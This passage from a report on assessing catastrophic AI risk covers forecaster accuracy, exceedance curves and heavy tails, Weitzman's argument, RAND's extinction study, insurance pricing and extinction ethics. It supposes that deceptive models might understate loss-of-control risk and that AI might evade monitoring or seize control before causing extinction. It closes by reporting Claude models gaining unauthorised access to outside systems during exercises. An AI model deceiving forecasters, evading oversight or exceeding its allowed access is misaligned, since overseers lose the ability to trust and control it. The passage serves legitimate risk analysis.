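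Good Judgment disputes the comparison, though it sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the result. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and competing. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many superforecasters think AI does best where data are plentiful and worse on political questions with little data.

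A live contest avoids the first objection. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer of 2026. The margin had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 2026 difference was far too small to be statistically significant, so the bots are now roughly as good as the professionals on questions of this kind.

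Catastrophes have no price history or database for a model to use. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the ForecastBench questions that come with a market price and found that none of 527 forecasters had reliably beaten the price they received, so copying it would have been a good strategy. For an AI catastrophe, the closest equivalent to a market price is a published expert estimate, such as the panel's 2%, which a model that searches the web is likely to find.

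That makes the forecasts partly circular. Suppose that panel members see the dashboard's 6% and raise their own estimates to 4%, and that the models then find the new panel results and forecast 5%. The panel and the models would seem to be converging, without any new evidence about AI. The institute could measure part of this effect by running the same models with and without access to earlier forecasts, but some of those forecasts would still be in the models' training data.

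Four models are also less diverse than four independent people. At launch, all four came from either OpenAI or Anthropic, which train their models on much of the same text and influence how the models discuss the dangers of AI. The models might agree because of that training. Models that were deceiving people might also deliberately give low estimates for loss of control, which would make their forecasts least trustworthy when the danger was greatest.

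AI models can also simulate experts in a structured elicitation. Murray and colleagues used them this way for most of their cyberattack scenarios. The simulated experts' estimates were lower than the human experts', but estimates from the models on the dashboard are higher. An assessor therefore can't correct AI models' estimates by moving them all in the same direction.

### Whether short-term accuracy carries over

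The case for trusting good short-term forecasters is that some of their habits help with any question. They look for comparable cases, notice when a scenario requires many things to happen, and revise their estimates when they learn something new. They also get frequent feedback on their forecasts of ordinary events, while specialists in catastrophic risk never get such feedback on their forecasts of catastrophes.

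Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens will do little to show which group's forecasts were better. The sceptics gave a 99.88% probability of reaching 2100 without an existential catastrophe, and the concerned group gave 80%. If none happens by then, the evidence would favour the sceptics by only 99.88/80, or about 1.25 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the concerned group by about 170 to 1, but there might be no survivors to learn from it.

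When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-term questions in 2025, it found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on them and their estimates of long-term risk. There were good forecasters among both the worried and the unworried participants, so an assessor could not settle the dispute by relying only on the most accurate forecasters.

Forecasters have also been unusually bad at predicting AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a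 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, that year, but AI solved one within months.

This error probably makes estimates of catastrophe too low, and the panel's scenarios give a rough idea of the amount. Suppose for simplicity that progress must be either slow, with a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2050, or rapid, with a 5% chance. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 25% likely should say 2% overall:

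0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%

If they raise the 25% to 75%, the answer becomes 4%, and even certainty of rapid progress would bring it only to 5%. Misjudging the speed of AI progress could therefore explain a several-fold difference between forecasts, but not why one group says 20% and another 0.12%. Those groups must also disagree about what happens once very capable AI exists, and predicting benchmark scores more accurately would not resolve that disagreement.

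Risk assessment often depends on conditional questions, such as how likely an epidemic would be if a particular safeguard were in place. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models in about late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander reports that experts expect the models to improve gradually at conditional questions and think they are still worse at them than the best human forecasters. A conditional forecast also may not show cause and effect. Governments might require a safeguard only after a frightening incident, so the years with the safeguard could be more dangerous than the years without it, even if it worked well.

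To study this, researchers at the institute are using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can return to a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to see what the change caused. The results will show whether a model can tell causation from correlation in a world with fixed rules, but not whether it understands how a government would respond to an escaped AI system.

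Forecasters can contribute more if the assessor asks about nearer events that bear on the catastrophe. In another of the institute's projects, researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find questions whose answers would change their minds about extinction. They then asked eight superforecasters how much each answer would change their estimates. Among questions due to resolve in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. For loss of control, the assessor might ask whether, before 2030, an AI agent will evade its developer's monitoring for a month. The assessor can learn the answer within a few years, see which experts expected it, and check whether all the experts revise their estimates as they said they would.

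## Estimating how bad the consequences could be

In the 2025 study of biological risk, experts estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. An epidemic that kills 150,000 people and one that kills 150 million would both count. A health ministry deciding how much protective equipment to buy therefore also needs an estimate of how large the harm could be.

### What the estimate has to specify

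A death toll is only part of that estimate. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, cites earlier work that describes a harm by its type, severity, geographic scale, reversibility and timeframe, and by who suffers it. The answers differ greatly between the two test cases:

| | AI-assisted pandemic | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Deaths, illness, lost income | Loss of the ability to correct or stop AI systems, perhaps followed by deaths |
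| Who bears it | Mostly people with no connection to the developer | Everyone alive, and people born later |
| Size | From a few deaths to billions | Depends on what the systems do next |
| Duration | Usually a few years | Possibly permanent |
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo the deaths, but a society can recover | None, if the loss is permanent |

The assessor also has to decide which indirect effects to count. Chin distinguishes first-order effects, such as mass unemployment caused by automation, from second-order effects, such as the political breakdown that might follow. This choice can change the total severalfold. For 2020 and 2021, countries reported about 5.4 million deaths from Covid-19, while the World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths. The larger figure includes deaths from unrecorded infections and deaths of people whom hospitals were too full to treat.

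Many organisations then convert the estimate to a level on a severity scale. A scale made for ordinary emergencies can put catastrophes of very different sizes at the same level. In the British government's 2023 risk register, the top level for deaths began just above 1,000, so an outbreak that killed 2,000 people and one that killed 20 million would have received the same score. Wisakanto and colleagues use much wider bands, which avoid this problem except at the top of the scale.

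### Worst cases and exceedance curves

The simplest way to estimate consequences is to use a single worst case. For most AI catastrophes that would be human extinction, since a pessimistic assessor can extend almost any scenario that far. But if every risk had the same worst case, the assessor could not rank them by severity.

The British government uses a "reasonable worst case" in its national risk assessment. For each risk, officials describe the worst plausible scenario, excluding highly unlikely variations, and estimate its likelihood. Such a scenario is specific enough for hospitals and emergency services to plan for. But officials must judge which variations are too unlikely to include, and those may account for most of the expected harm. Planners may also neglect scenarios other than the one they chose. Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19 concluded in 2024 that the country had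 prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans concentrated on influenza.

A full distribution gives the chance of every level of harm. Insurers usually draw it as an exceedance curve, which shows the chance that harm over a stated period will reach or exceed each level x:

S(x) = P(harm ≥ x)

The curve starts high on the left, where the harms are small, and falls towards zero on the right. The table gives three points on a curve for a hypothetical risk over ten years, assuming that at most one of the outcomes can happen.

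| Outcome | Chance | Chance of at least this many deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths | 10% | 11.01% | 100 |
| 1 million deaths | 1% | 1.01% | 10,000 |
| 8 billion deaths | 0.01% | 0.01% | 800,000 |

Expected deaths total 810,100, which is also the area under the curve, yet there is an 89% chance that nobody dies. The worst case is 8 billion deaths, and the reasonable worst case is 1 million if officials ignore anything less likely than 1 in 1,000. Any one of these figures alone would give a poor idea of the risk.

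The outcome in the last row accounts for almost 99% of the expected deaths, and its likelihood is the hardest to estimate. An assessor might base the 10% on past accidents, but there are no past human extinctions on which to base the 0.01%. If the true figure is 0.001%, the total falls to 90,100, and if it is 0.1%, the total rises to about 8 million. Doubling the 10% adds only 100 expected deaths.

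This affects which controls look worthwhile. Halving the chance of the million-death outcome would prevent 5,000 expected deaths. Reducing the chance of extinction by one hundredth, from 0.01% to 0.0099%, would prevent 8,000, but nobody could measure such a small change. An assessor who publishes the whole curve at least lets readers see how much of the total depends on the most extreme outcomes.

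### Heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are common enough to matter a great deal. Adult height has a thin tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. Deaths in epidemics have a heavy tail, because the worst epidemic can kill more people than hundreds of others combined. The average of a short record of such events will usually be too low, because the record probably doesn't include the worst ones.

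Some tails are so heavy that the average is infinite. Under a power law, the chance of at least x deaths is proportional to x^(−α), and the average is finite only if α is greater than 1, meaning that a tenfold increase in deaths makes an event more than ten times rarer. In the earlier example, biological attacks that killed at least 10 people happened once a decade, and each tenfold increase in deaths made them only three times rarer (α ≈ 0.48). Each tenfold step therefore adds about 3.3 times as many expected deaths as the one before, so the total grows without limit.

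Real attacks cannot kill more people than exist, so the true average is finite. But the estimate depends heavily on the maximum the assessor chooses. In this example, the expected number of deaths is about 7,800 a year if no attack can kill more than 80 million people, and about 86,000 a year if the maximum is 8 billion.

### Weitzman's argument

In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman made a more general argument about climate change, in which an assessor has only a few observations from which to estimate how widely outcomes vary. If outcomes follow a bell curve with a known spread, the chance of an outcome more than five standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If the assessor must estimate the spread from four observations, the chance is about 1 in 270. Not knowing the spread makes the tail heavy, even though the bell curve itself has a thin tail.

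Weitzman combined this with a standard assumption in economics, that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who consume less. In a common version, its value is C^(−η), where C is how much people already consume. With η = 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. As consumption approaches zero, this value rises without limit, and Weitzman showed that it can rise faster than the probabilities fall, which makes the expected value of an extra unit in the future infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that society should give up almost everything today to have slightly more in a catastrophe. More data would make the tail thinner, but the expected value would remain infinite with any finite amount of data.

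Weitzman warned that a cost-benefit analysis can depend almost entirely on how the analyst treats extreme outcomes, including those left out for convenience. He did not recommend spending everything on climate change.

One objection is that no loss is infinitely bad. People accept a small risk of death for a modest benefit when they drive to a restaurant, so an analyst should limit how bad the worst outcome can be. Weitzman accepted that a limit was necessary, but thought the answer would depend heavily on where the analyst set it, as it does in the example of biological attacks.

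William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result holds only under special conditions, when the tail is heavy enough and aversion to risk is strong enough. The same argument could also apply to asteroids, engineered diseases and AI, but a government cannot spend nearly everything it has on each. Restrictions on AI might have a heavy tail of their own, for example if they delayed a vaccine against a natural pandemic that killed a billion people.

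These objections rule out an infinite average loss, but Weitzman's warning is still relevant to AI. Someone assessing the risk of loss of control has even fewer observations than a climate scientist and no established physical theory. If the assessor reports an average loss, readers need to know what maximum loss the assessor assumed and how much the average would change under a different maximum.

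### Could AI kill everyone?

Whether the maximum should be 8 billion deaths depends partly on whether extinction is physically achievable. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 report from the research organisation RAND, examined whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether one would try. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it.

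The researchers studied three routes. The table combines Vermeer's account with passages from the report that The Sociable quoted in *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

| Route | What it would require | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Control of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, or deception of the people who control them | No plausible way to cause extinction, because some people would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter |
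| Engineered pathogens | Designing, producing and spreading them worldwide, then reaching communities that had isolated themselves | The team could not tell whether extinction was likely, but could not rule it out |
| Heating the planet | Secretly producing a few hundred megatons of gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide | A true extinction threat, although it was unclear how AI would be instrumental |

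An AI would also need the objective of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep working without human maintainers. The last would be hard to achieve because today's data centres would lose power soon after the people who run the electricity grid died. RAND concluded that extinction by any of these routes was implausible unless someone or something intended it, and that even then the obstacles would be considerable.

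The gas scenario came close to disproving the team's hypothesis, because a sufficiently capable actor could use gas to make the Earth uninhabitable. The study's more reassuring findings cover only the routes it examined, and a capable AI might find another or combine several. For example, the report mentions using nuclear weapons against people who had survived a pathogen.

RAND's analysis is most useful for distinguishing mass death from extinction. Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. If 800,000 survivors increased by 1% a year, the population would return to 8 billion in about 930 years. However, the survivors might die out before then. RAND warned that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster, and according to ÓhÉigeartaigh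 and Higgins, some past natural cataclysms might wipe out humans if they happened today.

Expected deaths barely register this distinction. If the last row of the earlier table described a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people instead of everyone, its contribution would fall from 800,000 deaths to 799,920. An assessor who cares about survival needs a separate likelihood for it:

P(extinction) = P(mass death) × P(survivors die out, given mass death)

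Different controls affect the two factors. Detecting an outbreak early reduces the chance of mass death. A well-stocked refuge on a remote island would barely reduce the death toll but could prevent extinction.

#### The objection that control comes first

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) argues that RAND studied the wrong problem, because an AI could take control first and cause extinction later, by any method and with no need to hurry. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in a country to take control of it. The Observatory's example is the Netherlands, a country of 9 million that surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the population. A similar share of humanity would be about 1 million people.

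The Rotterdam comparison is weak as a measurement. The Dutch army had already been fighting an invasion for several days, and the invaders had soldiers and officials who could occupy the country. One commenter also complained that the Observatory had unfairly changed the criterion, because RAND had deliberately considered only ways of killing everyone.

The point about the order of events is stronger. An AI that was already in control could keep people alive to run the power stations until robots replaced them, which would remove one of the main obstacles RAND identified. RAND's study therefore helps in estimating the consequences of an AI-assisted pandemic, but much less in estimating the consequences of losing control. For that risk, the assessor has to estimate what the AI systems would do over decades, and the number of people who died in the takeover may be of very little help.

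### Writing the disaster first

For catastrophes that most people survive, an assessor can imagine an event in detail and ask specialists what it would cost. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose making this a regular procedure. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has yet imagined. Each round of the procedure is meant to move one event out of the last group:

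1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. Insurance underwriters, who normally decide what to charge for a policy, estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for catastrophes that have actually happened.
4. The agency combines all the estimates, publishes them with the story, and starts again.

In one story, a terrorist uses an AI model to choose a toxic substance, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it in 20 New York subway cars that 5,000 people pass through. Such a story should include a point where a different action would have prevented the loss. Here, a suspicious request to the model could have prompted the authorities to check laboratories for the necessary materials. The story can therefore suggest a control even if nobody trusts the underwriters' numbers.

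#### From stories to a random process

The estimates feed a model in which losses arrive as sudden jumps at random times. If events of type k happen λₖ times a year on average and each costs ξₖ on average, then:

expected yearly loss = the sum, over all types, of λₖ × ξₖ

Suppose underwriters expect an attack like the one on the subway once in 200 years, at an average cost of $30 billion, and an AI-enabled attack on the electricity grid once in 50 years, at an average cost of $100 billion. The expected annual loss is $150 million from the first and $2 billion from the second, or $2.15 billion in total.

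The model also gives the chance of at least one event in T years, which is 1 − e^(−λT). Over ten years, that is about 5% for the subway attack and 18% for the grid attack. If every event cost the average for its type, the chance of at least one loss of $30 billion or more in that period would be 22%, and of $100 billion or more, 18%. These are two points on an exceedance curve for the largest single loss. With more stories and a range of costs for each, the agency could draw the rest of the curve.

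The full model includes both jumps and gradual losses, but the procedure omits the gradual losses by design. It would therefore miss a catastrophe that builds up gradually unless someone wrote a scenario for the final collapse.

#### Does speculation improve the estimate?

Carpenter and colleagues compare this procedure with that of an analyst who does not speculate systematically and notices only a share π of the imagined risk. That analyst underestimates the expected loss from each type of event by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. If π is 25%, the analyst in the example counts only about $0.54 billion of the $2.15 billion.

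This result is weaker than it looks, because the shortfall is measured against the speculators' estimate. If the underwriters have overestimated the frequency of the grid attack tenfold, the analyst who ignored most of it may be closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' cost estimates, but assume these errors average out to zero. Underwriters who have all read the same alarming story, or who all doubt that AI is dangerous, could easily be wrong in the same direction.

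Keeping the writers and underwriters separate offers some protection against exaggeration. Writers may exaggerate because their job is to imagine disasters, but independent underwriters can give an implausible story a very low frequency. Carpenter and colleagues show that this corrects an overestimate if the underwriters become more careful as the imagined disaster gets larger. The paper reports no trial of the procedure, so it doesn't establish whether they would.

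The mathematics also excludes the hardest cases. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the expected loss is finite, which rules out Weitzman's problem, and their proofs use moment-generating functions, which power laws don't have. They acknowledge other gaps, such as clusters of events after someone discovers a new method of attack. A misaligned AI might also choose an action that people had not imagined, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some of the stories secret, though that would make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates.

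### Copying the terrorism insurance programme

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States government agreed to share insurers' losses from large terrorist attacks, and the country already runs an exercise to price hypothetical attacks. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) draws on this exercise and proposes that the government have the most severe AI risks priced in the same way.

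Since 2016, the Treasury has collected these estimates through a yearly "data call". According to Carpenter's AI Frontiers article, the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office outlines one scenario each year. In one, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta and scatters radioactive caesium, which the wind carries about 10 kilometres. Insurers have to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack has ever happened, but insurers know which buildings and employers they cover in the affected area, so they can make a reasonable estimate.

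The loss-sharing also gives insurers a reason to take the risk seriously. Sartain (2025), in *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, explains that each insurer first pays a deductible. The Treasury must recover 140% of federal payments up to an industry-wide amount, which was about $53.9 billion at the time, and may choose whether to recover payments above it.

The analogy works best for a limited AI disaster, such as an attack that shuts down one region's electricity grid. The government could specify the affected power stations and the length of the blackout, and insurers could look up their customers. This would give an assessor a much better cost estimate than a survey of AI researchers.

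This kind of scenario exercise works less well for estimating likelihood. The Atlanta exercise covers the losses if the bomb explodes, but not how often such bombs will explode. *Dark Speculation* adds underwriters' estimates of frequency, the part for which insurers have the least relevant data. More detail makes the loss easier to calculate but the scenario less likely. A bomb at one Atlanta street corner at 11 a.m. on a particular day has almost no chance of happening, so underwriters would have to estimate the frequency of all sufficiently similar attacks, which would require a definition of "similar".

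Large AI disasters would also be harder to insure against than a car bomb. An insurer can spread the risk of local attacks across many cities, but FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, told the Treasury that one cyberattack can produce claims across an insurer's whole portfolio. AI tools that discover software flaws increase this risk, because thousands of organisations may use the same vulnerable software. Even without AI, losses from weapons of mass destruction can exceed what insurers are able to pay. *Actuaries to White House* (Insurance Journal, 2006) reports an American Academy of Actuaries estimate of $778 billion in possible insured losses from a large chemical, nuclear, biological or radiological attack on New York, about 14 times the industry-wide amount in Sartain's testimony.

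Anthropic warned potential investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers as already withdrawing from AI. An insurer that has excluded AI from its policies could truthfully answer a data call about an imagined AI disaster by reporting zero losses.

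AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds to cover losses that insurers cannot. Investors in these bonds receive extra interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The interest they demand would also provide an estimate of the risk. If investors accepted an extra 3% a year on a bond that would lose everything in a specified AI disaster, they would probably think the disaster had less than a 3% chance of happening each year, since they would want some reward for taking the risk. Like insurance, the bonds could not cover extinction, so their price would not indicate how likely it is.

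Insurers also count only the losses they insure. An AI-assisted pandemic that killed a million people in countries with little life insurance could produce a smaller loss estimate than a month's disruption to American banks. The government should ask epidemiologists to estimate deaths from the pandemic and use insurers only to estimate the financial losses. No one could use insurance policies to calculate the damage from a permanent loss of control over AI.

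### Is extinction a different kind of harm?

In the earlier table, 8 billion deaths count as 8,000 times as bad as 1 million. Some philosophers think extinction would be far worse than that, because it would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later.

In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. With today's population, the second war would kill 80 million more people than the first. It would also end human history, which might otherwise continue for millions of years.

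Counting future people can make the expected loss from extinction far larger than any other loss in an assessment. If 10 billion people would live in each century for the next million years, extinction would prevent 100 trillion lives. A 0.01% chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 10 billion lives, instead of the 800,000 deaths in the table.

Other philosophers hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. On this view, people who never exist do not miss anything, so extinction is at the top of the ordinary severity scale only because it kills everyone alive. Most people would say it was wrong to adopt a policy that polluted the world for centuries, but this view makes it hard to explain why. The policy would also change who met whom and which children were born, so the people living in the polluted world would owe their existence to it, and it would be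 hard to say that it had harmed them.

Counting all future lives can lead to conclusions that are hard to accept. If extinction would prevent 100 trillion future lives, reducing its chance by 1 in 10 billion would save 10,000 lives on average. On this view, a government should choose that reduction over saving 9,000 people from certain death. Few people would accept that, especially as nobody could check whether the policy had worked. The calculation also assumes that future lives would be good. If they would mostly contain suffering, preventing them would not be a loss.

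Other reasons to treat extinction separately don't depend on counting unborn people. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what people care about, such as research or the survival of a tradition, would lose its point if humanity were about to end. Extinction also removes any chance to correct the mistake that caused it. An assessor who accepts these reasons could put extinction in its own category without deciding how many lives it is worth.

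The dispute over counting future people may not change which risk ranks first. In the table, the outcome with 1 million deaths contributes 10,000 expected deaths. If only people alive today count, extinction outweighs that outcome when the likelihood of extinction is above 1 in 800,000. Counting 100 trillion future people lowers that threshold to about 1 in 10 billion. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, far above both thresholds. Someone who accepts that estimate would rank extinction first on either view, but the two views would still differ greatly on how much to spend on preventing it.

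## How much confidence an estimate deserves

An assessor deciding whether to rely on an estimate, such as the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction caused by AI, has to judge how much confidence it deserves. Under ISO 31000, the assessor should consider confidence levels, but ISO doesn't define the term or explain how to choose a level.

The more confident an assessor is in a probability, the less new evidence should change it. Suppose two estimates both put the yearly chance of a laboratory accident at 1%. The first is based on 100 accidents in 10,000 laboratory-years. The second is an opinion that the assessor weights as if it were based on one accident in 100 laboratory-years. If an accident occurs in the next laboratory-year, the first estimate rises to 101/10,001, which is still about 1%, while the second rises to 2/101, or nearly 2%.

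Confidence in an estimate matters because few decisions about AI are single bets. A developer can often delay a release and run another test, which is much more useful if the result could double the estimate than if it would barely change it. Some statisticians see no need to report confidence separately, because someone making a single bet on next year's accidents should treat two equal estimates alike, even if one has stronger evidence behind it.

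### Strength of knowledge

Terje Aven has proposed that assessors report the strength of the knowledge behind each probability. In 2009, he and Roger Flage set out a simple way to grade it. Knowledge is strong if all four conditions in the table hold, and weak if the opposite of at least one is true. The entries for the two AI catastrophes are illustrative.

| Condition | AI-assisted pandemic | Loss of human control |
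|---|---|---|
| The assumptions are very reasonable | Yes for how a known virus spreads, doubtful for what attackers want | Doubtful, since many concern systems that nobody has built |
| There are plenty of reliable data | Yes for outbreaks, no for deliberate attacks | Only from tests and minor incidents |
| Experts broadly agree | In part | No; in one study the two camps' estimates were 0.12% and 20% |
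| People understand the processes involved and can predict them well | Yes for infection, no for attackers' choices | No |

Both catastrophes get an overall grade of "weak", so the grade doesn't help anyone compare them. Grading each input separately is more useful. For the pandemic, a health ministry would then see that it can rely on the figure for how fast a virus spreads but not on the number of would-be attackers. The condition that experts agree also needs care, because experts who have all read the same papers may agree without knowing much.

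Aven has also suggested that an organisation should accept a risk estimated at just below its limit only if the knowledge behind the estimate is graded as strong. If that knowledge were weaker, a developer with a limit of 0.1% and an estimate of 0.08% would have to reduce the risk further or learn more about it.

### When the analysis itself may be wrong

In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that a calculated probability applies only if the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the analysis is sound, the overall probability is:

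P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an analysis gives a risk of one in a million. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, and the risk would be 1% if it did:

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000011

The risk is about 11 in a million, and about ten of the 11 come from the possible flaw. Refining the calculation would therefore achieve almost nothing:

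| Calculated risk | Chance of a flaw | Risk if there is a flaw | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 11 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10 in a million |
| 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 30% | 5% | 1.6% |

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the model hardly changes the estimate when the calculated risk is 5%. But models of AI risk are new and untested, so the chance of a flaw is probably much higher. In the last row, allowing for a flaw multiplies the calculated risk by 16.

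An estimate may be wrong because of a flaw in the theory, in how the analysts applied it, or in the arithmetic. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released about 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute very little. Rechecking their arithmetic would not have revealed the mistake.

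A flaw can also make a risk look too high, but organisations may be more likely to underestimate risks. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) cites research on over-optimism and points out that a high risk rating can delay a product or require spending on controls.

An obvious objection to the formula is that it relies on two guesses, the chance that an analysis is flawed and the risk if it is. A critic could add that the formula makes anything look dangerous. If someone guesses that the analysis of a new toaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the toaster has a 1% chance of destroying the world if it is, the formula gives at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that the toaster destroys the world. That would be too high a risk to justify selling it.

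The toaster example uses the wrong figure, 1%, for the risk if the analysis is flawed. That figure should be whatever a reasonable person would believe without the analysis, which for a toaster is practically zero. For AI, people disagree about what it should be. If the assessor replaces the 5% in the table's last row with the sceptics' 0.12%, the overall risk is 0.11%. With the concerned group's 20%, it is 6.1%. The assessor therefore cannot use the formula to settle how high the risk is.

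Considering the chance that an analysis is seriously flawed is more useful when the analysis claims that a risk is very small. If the risk would be 1% given a serious flaw, a developer who claims an overall risk of one in a million has to believe that the chance of such a flaw is below 1 in 10,000. Very few teams could defend that belief about a new kind of analysis.

The correction also suits calculated figures better than personal judgements. An expert who says 5% may already have allowed for the possibility of being wrong, in which case applying the formula would count that doubt twice.

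### Sensitivity analysis

Engineers normally test a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happens. For an AI catastrophe, this would mean waiting for the event the model is meant to help prevent. Jackson and colleagues described this problem in their September 2026 account of a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The participants discussed several partial checks but did not agree on a standard that an untested model should meet.

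A sensitivity analysis shows which inputs matter most. The earlier event tree for a pandemic multiplied four numbers and gave one pandemic in 2,000 years. The table changes one number at a time, using invented ranges:

| Input | Central value | Range | Resulting frequency of a pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks begun per year | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.4 | Once in 4,000 to once in 1,000 years |
| Chance of making a working pathogen | 5% | 0.5% to 20% | Once in 20,000 to once in 500 years |
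| Chance of release before the police intervene | 50% | 40% to 60% | Once in 2,500 to once in 1,700 years |
| Chance that a release causes a pandemic | 10% | 2% to 30% | Once in 10,000 to once in 670 years |

The chance of making a pathogen has the largest effect on the estimate, so the assessor should study that first. Better information about the police would hardly change the result. But changing one input at a time understates the total uncertainty. With all four inputs at the bottom of their ranges, the estimate is one pandemic every 250,000 years, and with all four at the top, it is one every 69 years.

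When the importance of one input depends on the others, analysts can use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total fairly among its causes. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers and triples their chance of success, so that damage rises from 1 to 6 units. If the analyst counts the extra attackers first, the attackers add 1 unit and the higher success rate adds 4. In the opposite order, the success rate adds 2 units and the attackers add 3. Averaging over both orders attributes 2 units to the number of attackers and 3 to the success rate.

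The assessor can repeat this with different experts' answers. If the success rate matters most every time, a developer can focus on it even if the experts disagree about the size of the risk. Jackson and colleagues describe this stability as a sign that a model is internally coherent, which doesn't guarantee that it matches the real world.

Changing the inputs cannot reveal a missing route to catastrophe or a wrong assumption about how the steps are connected. In the bow tie for loss of control, the assumption that barriers fail independently mattered more than any single input, but the preprint's sensitivity analysis did not vary it. Adding every possible connection is rarely practical, because somebody would have to estimate the strength of each one. Five inputs have ten pairs that might be related, and ten inputs have 45.

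### Testing parts of a model

Researchers can test a single step of a pandemic risk model by experiment, though they can't run an experiment on a pandemic. Suppose the model assumes that an AI system raises a beginner's chance of completing a laboratory procedure from 10% to 30%. Researchers could randomly give half of 200 beginners access to the system. If only 12 of the 100 with access succeed, the 30% is almost certainly wrong, because if it were right, the chance of so few successes would be below 1 in 10,000. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing such results with the model's estimates before adding them to the model. If analysts add the results first, the model will match the data only because they adjusted it to fit.

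A trial like this tests one number under particular conditions. Terrorists may be more determined than the volunteers and may have more time. The researchers would also need to repeat the trial as AI systems improve.

Historical data can test other parts, but such tests will become harder as criminals use AI for ordinary tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect records of attacks carried out without AI to become scarce, which would leave no reliable baseline. Researchers may then be able to measure uplift only by recruiting people and denying some of them access to AI.

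The workshop participants also wanted risk modellers to record every assumption, with the evidence for it and their confidence in it. For example, a pandemic model might assume that companies selling synthetic DNA will refuse suspicious orders. If an investigator buys dangerous sequences from several of them, the modellers can find and revise every estimate that depended on the assumption.

### Near misses

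A near miss can show whether a control works outside a planned test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

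Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some relevant transcripts, and staff discovered the fourth case while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviews developers' safety claims. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by the initial scan. The wider search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

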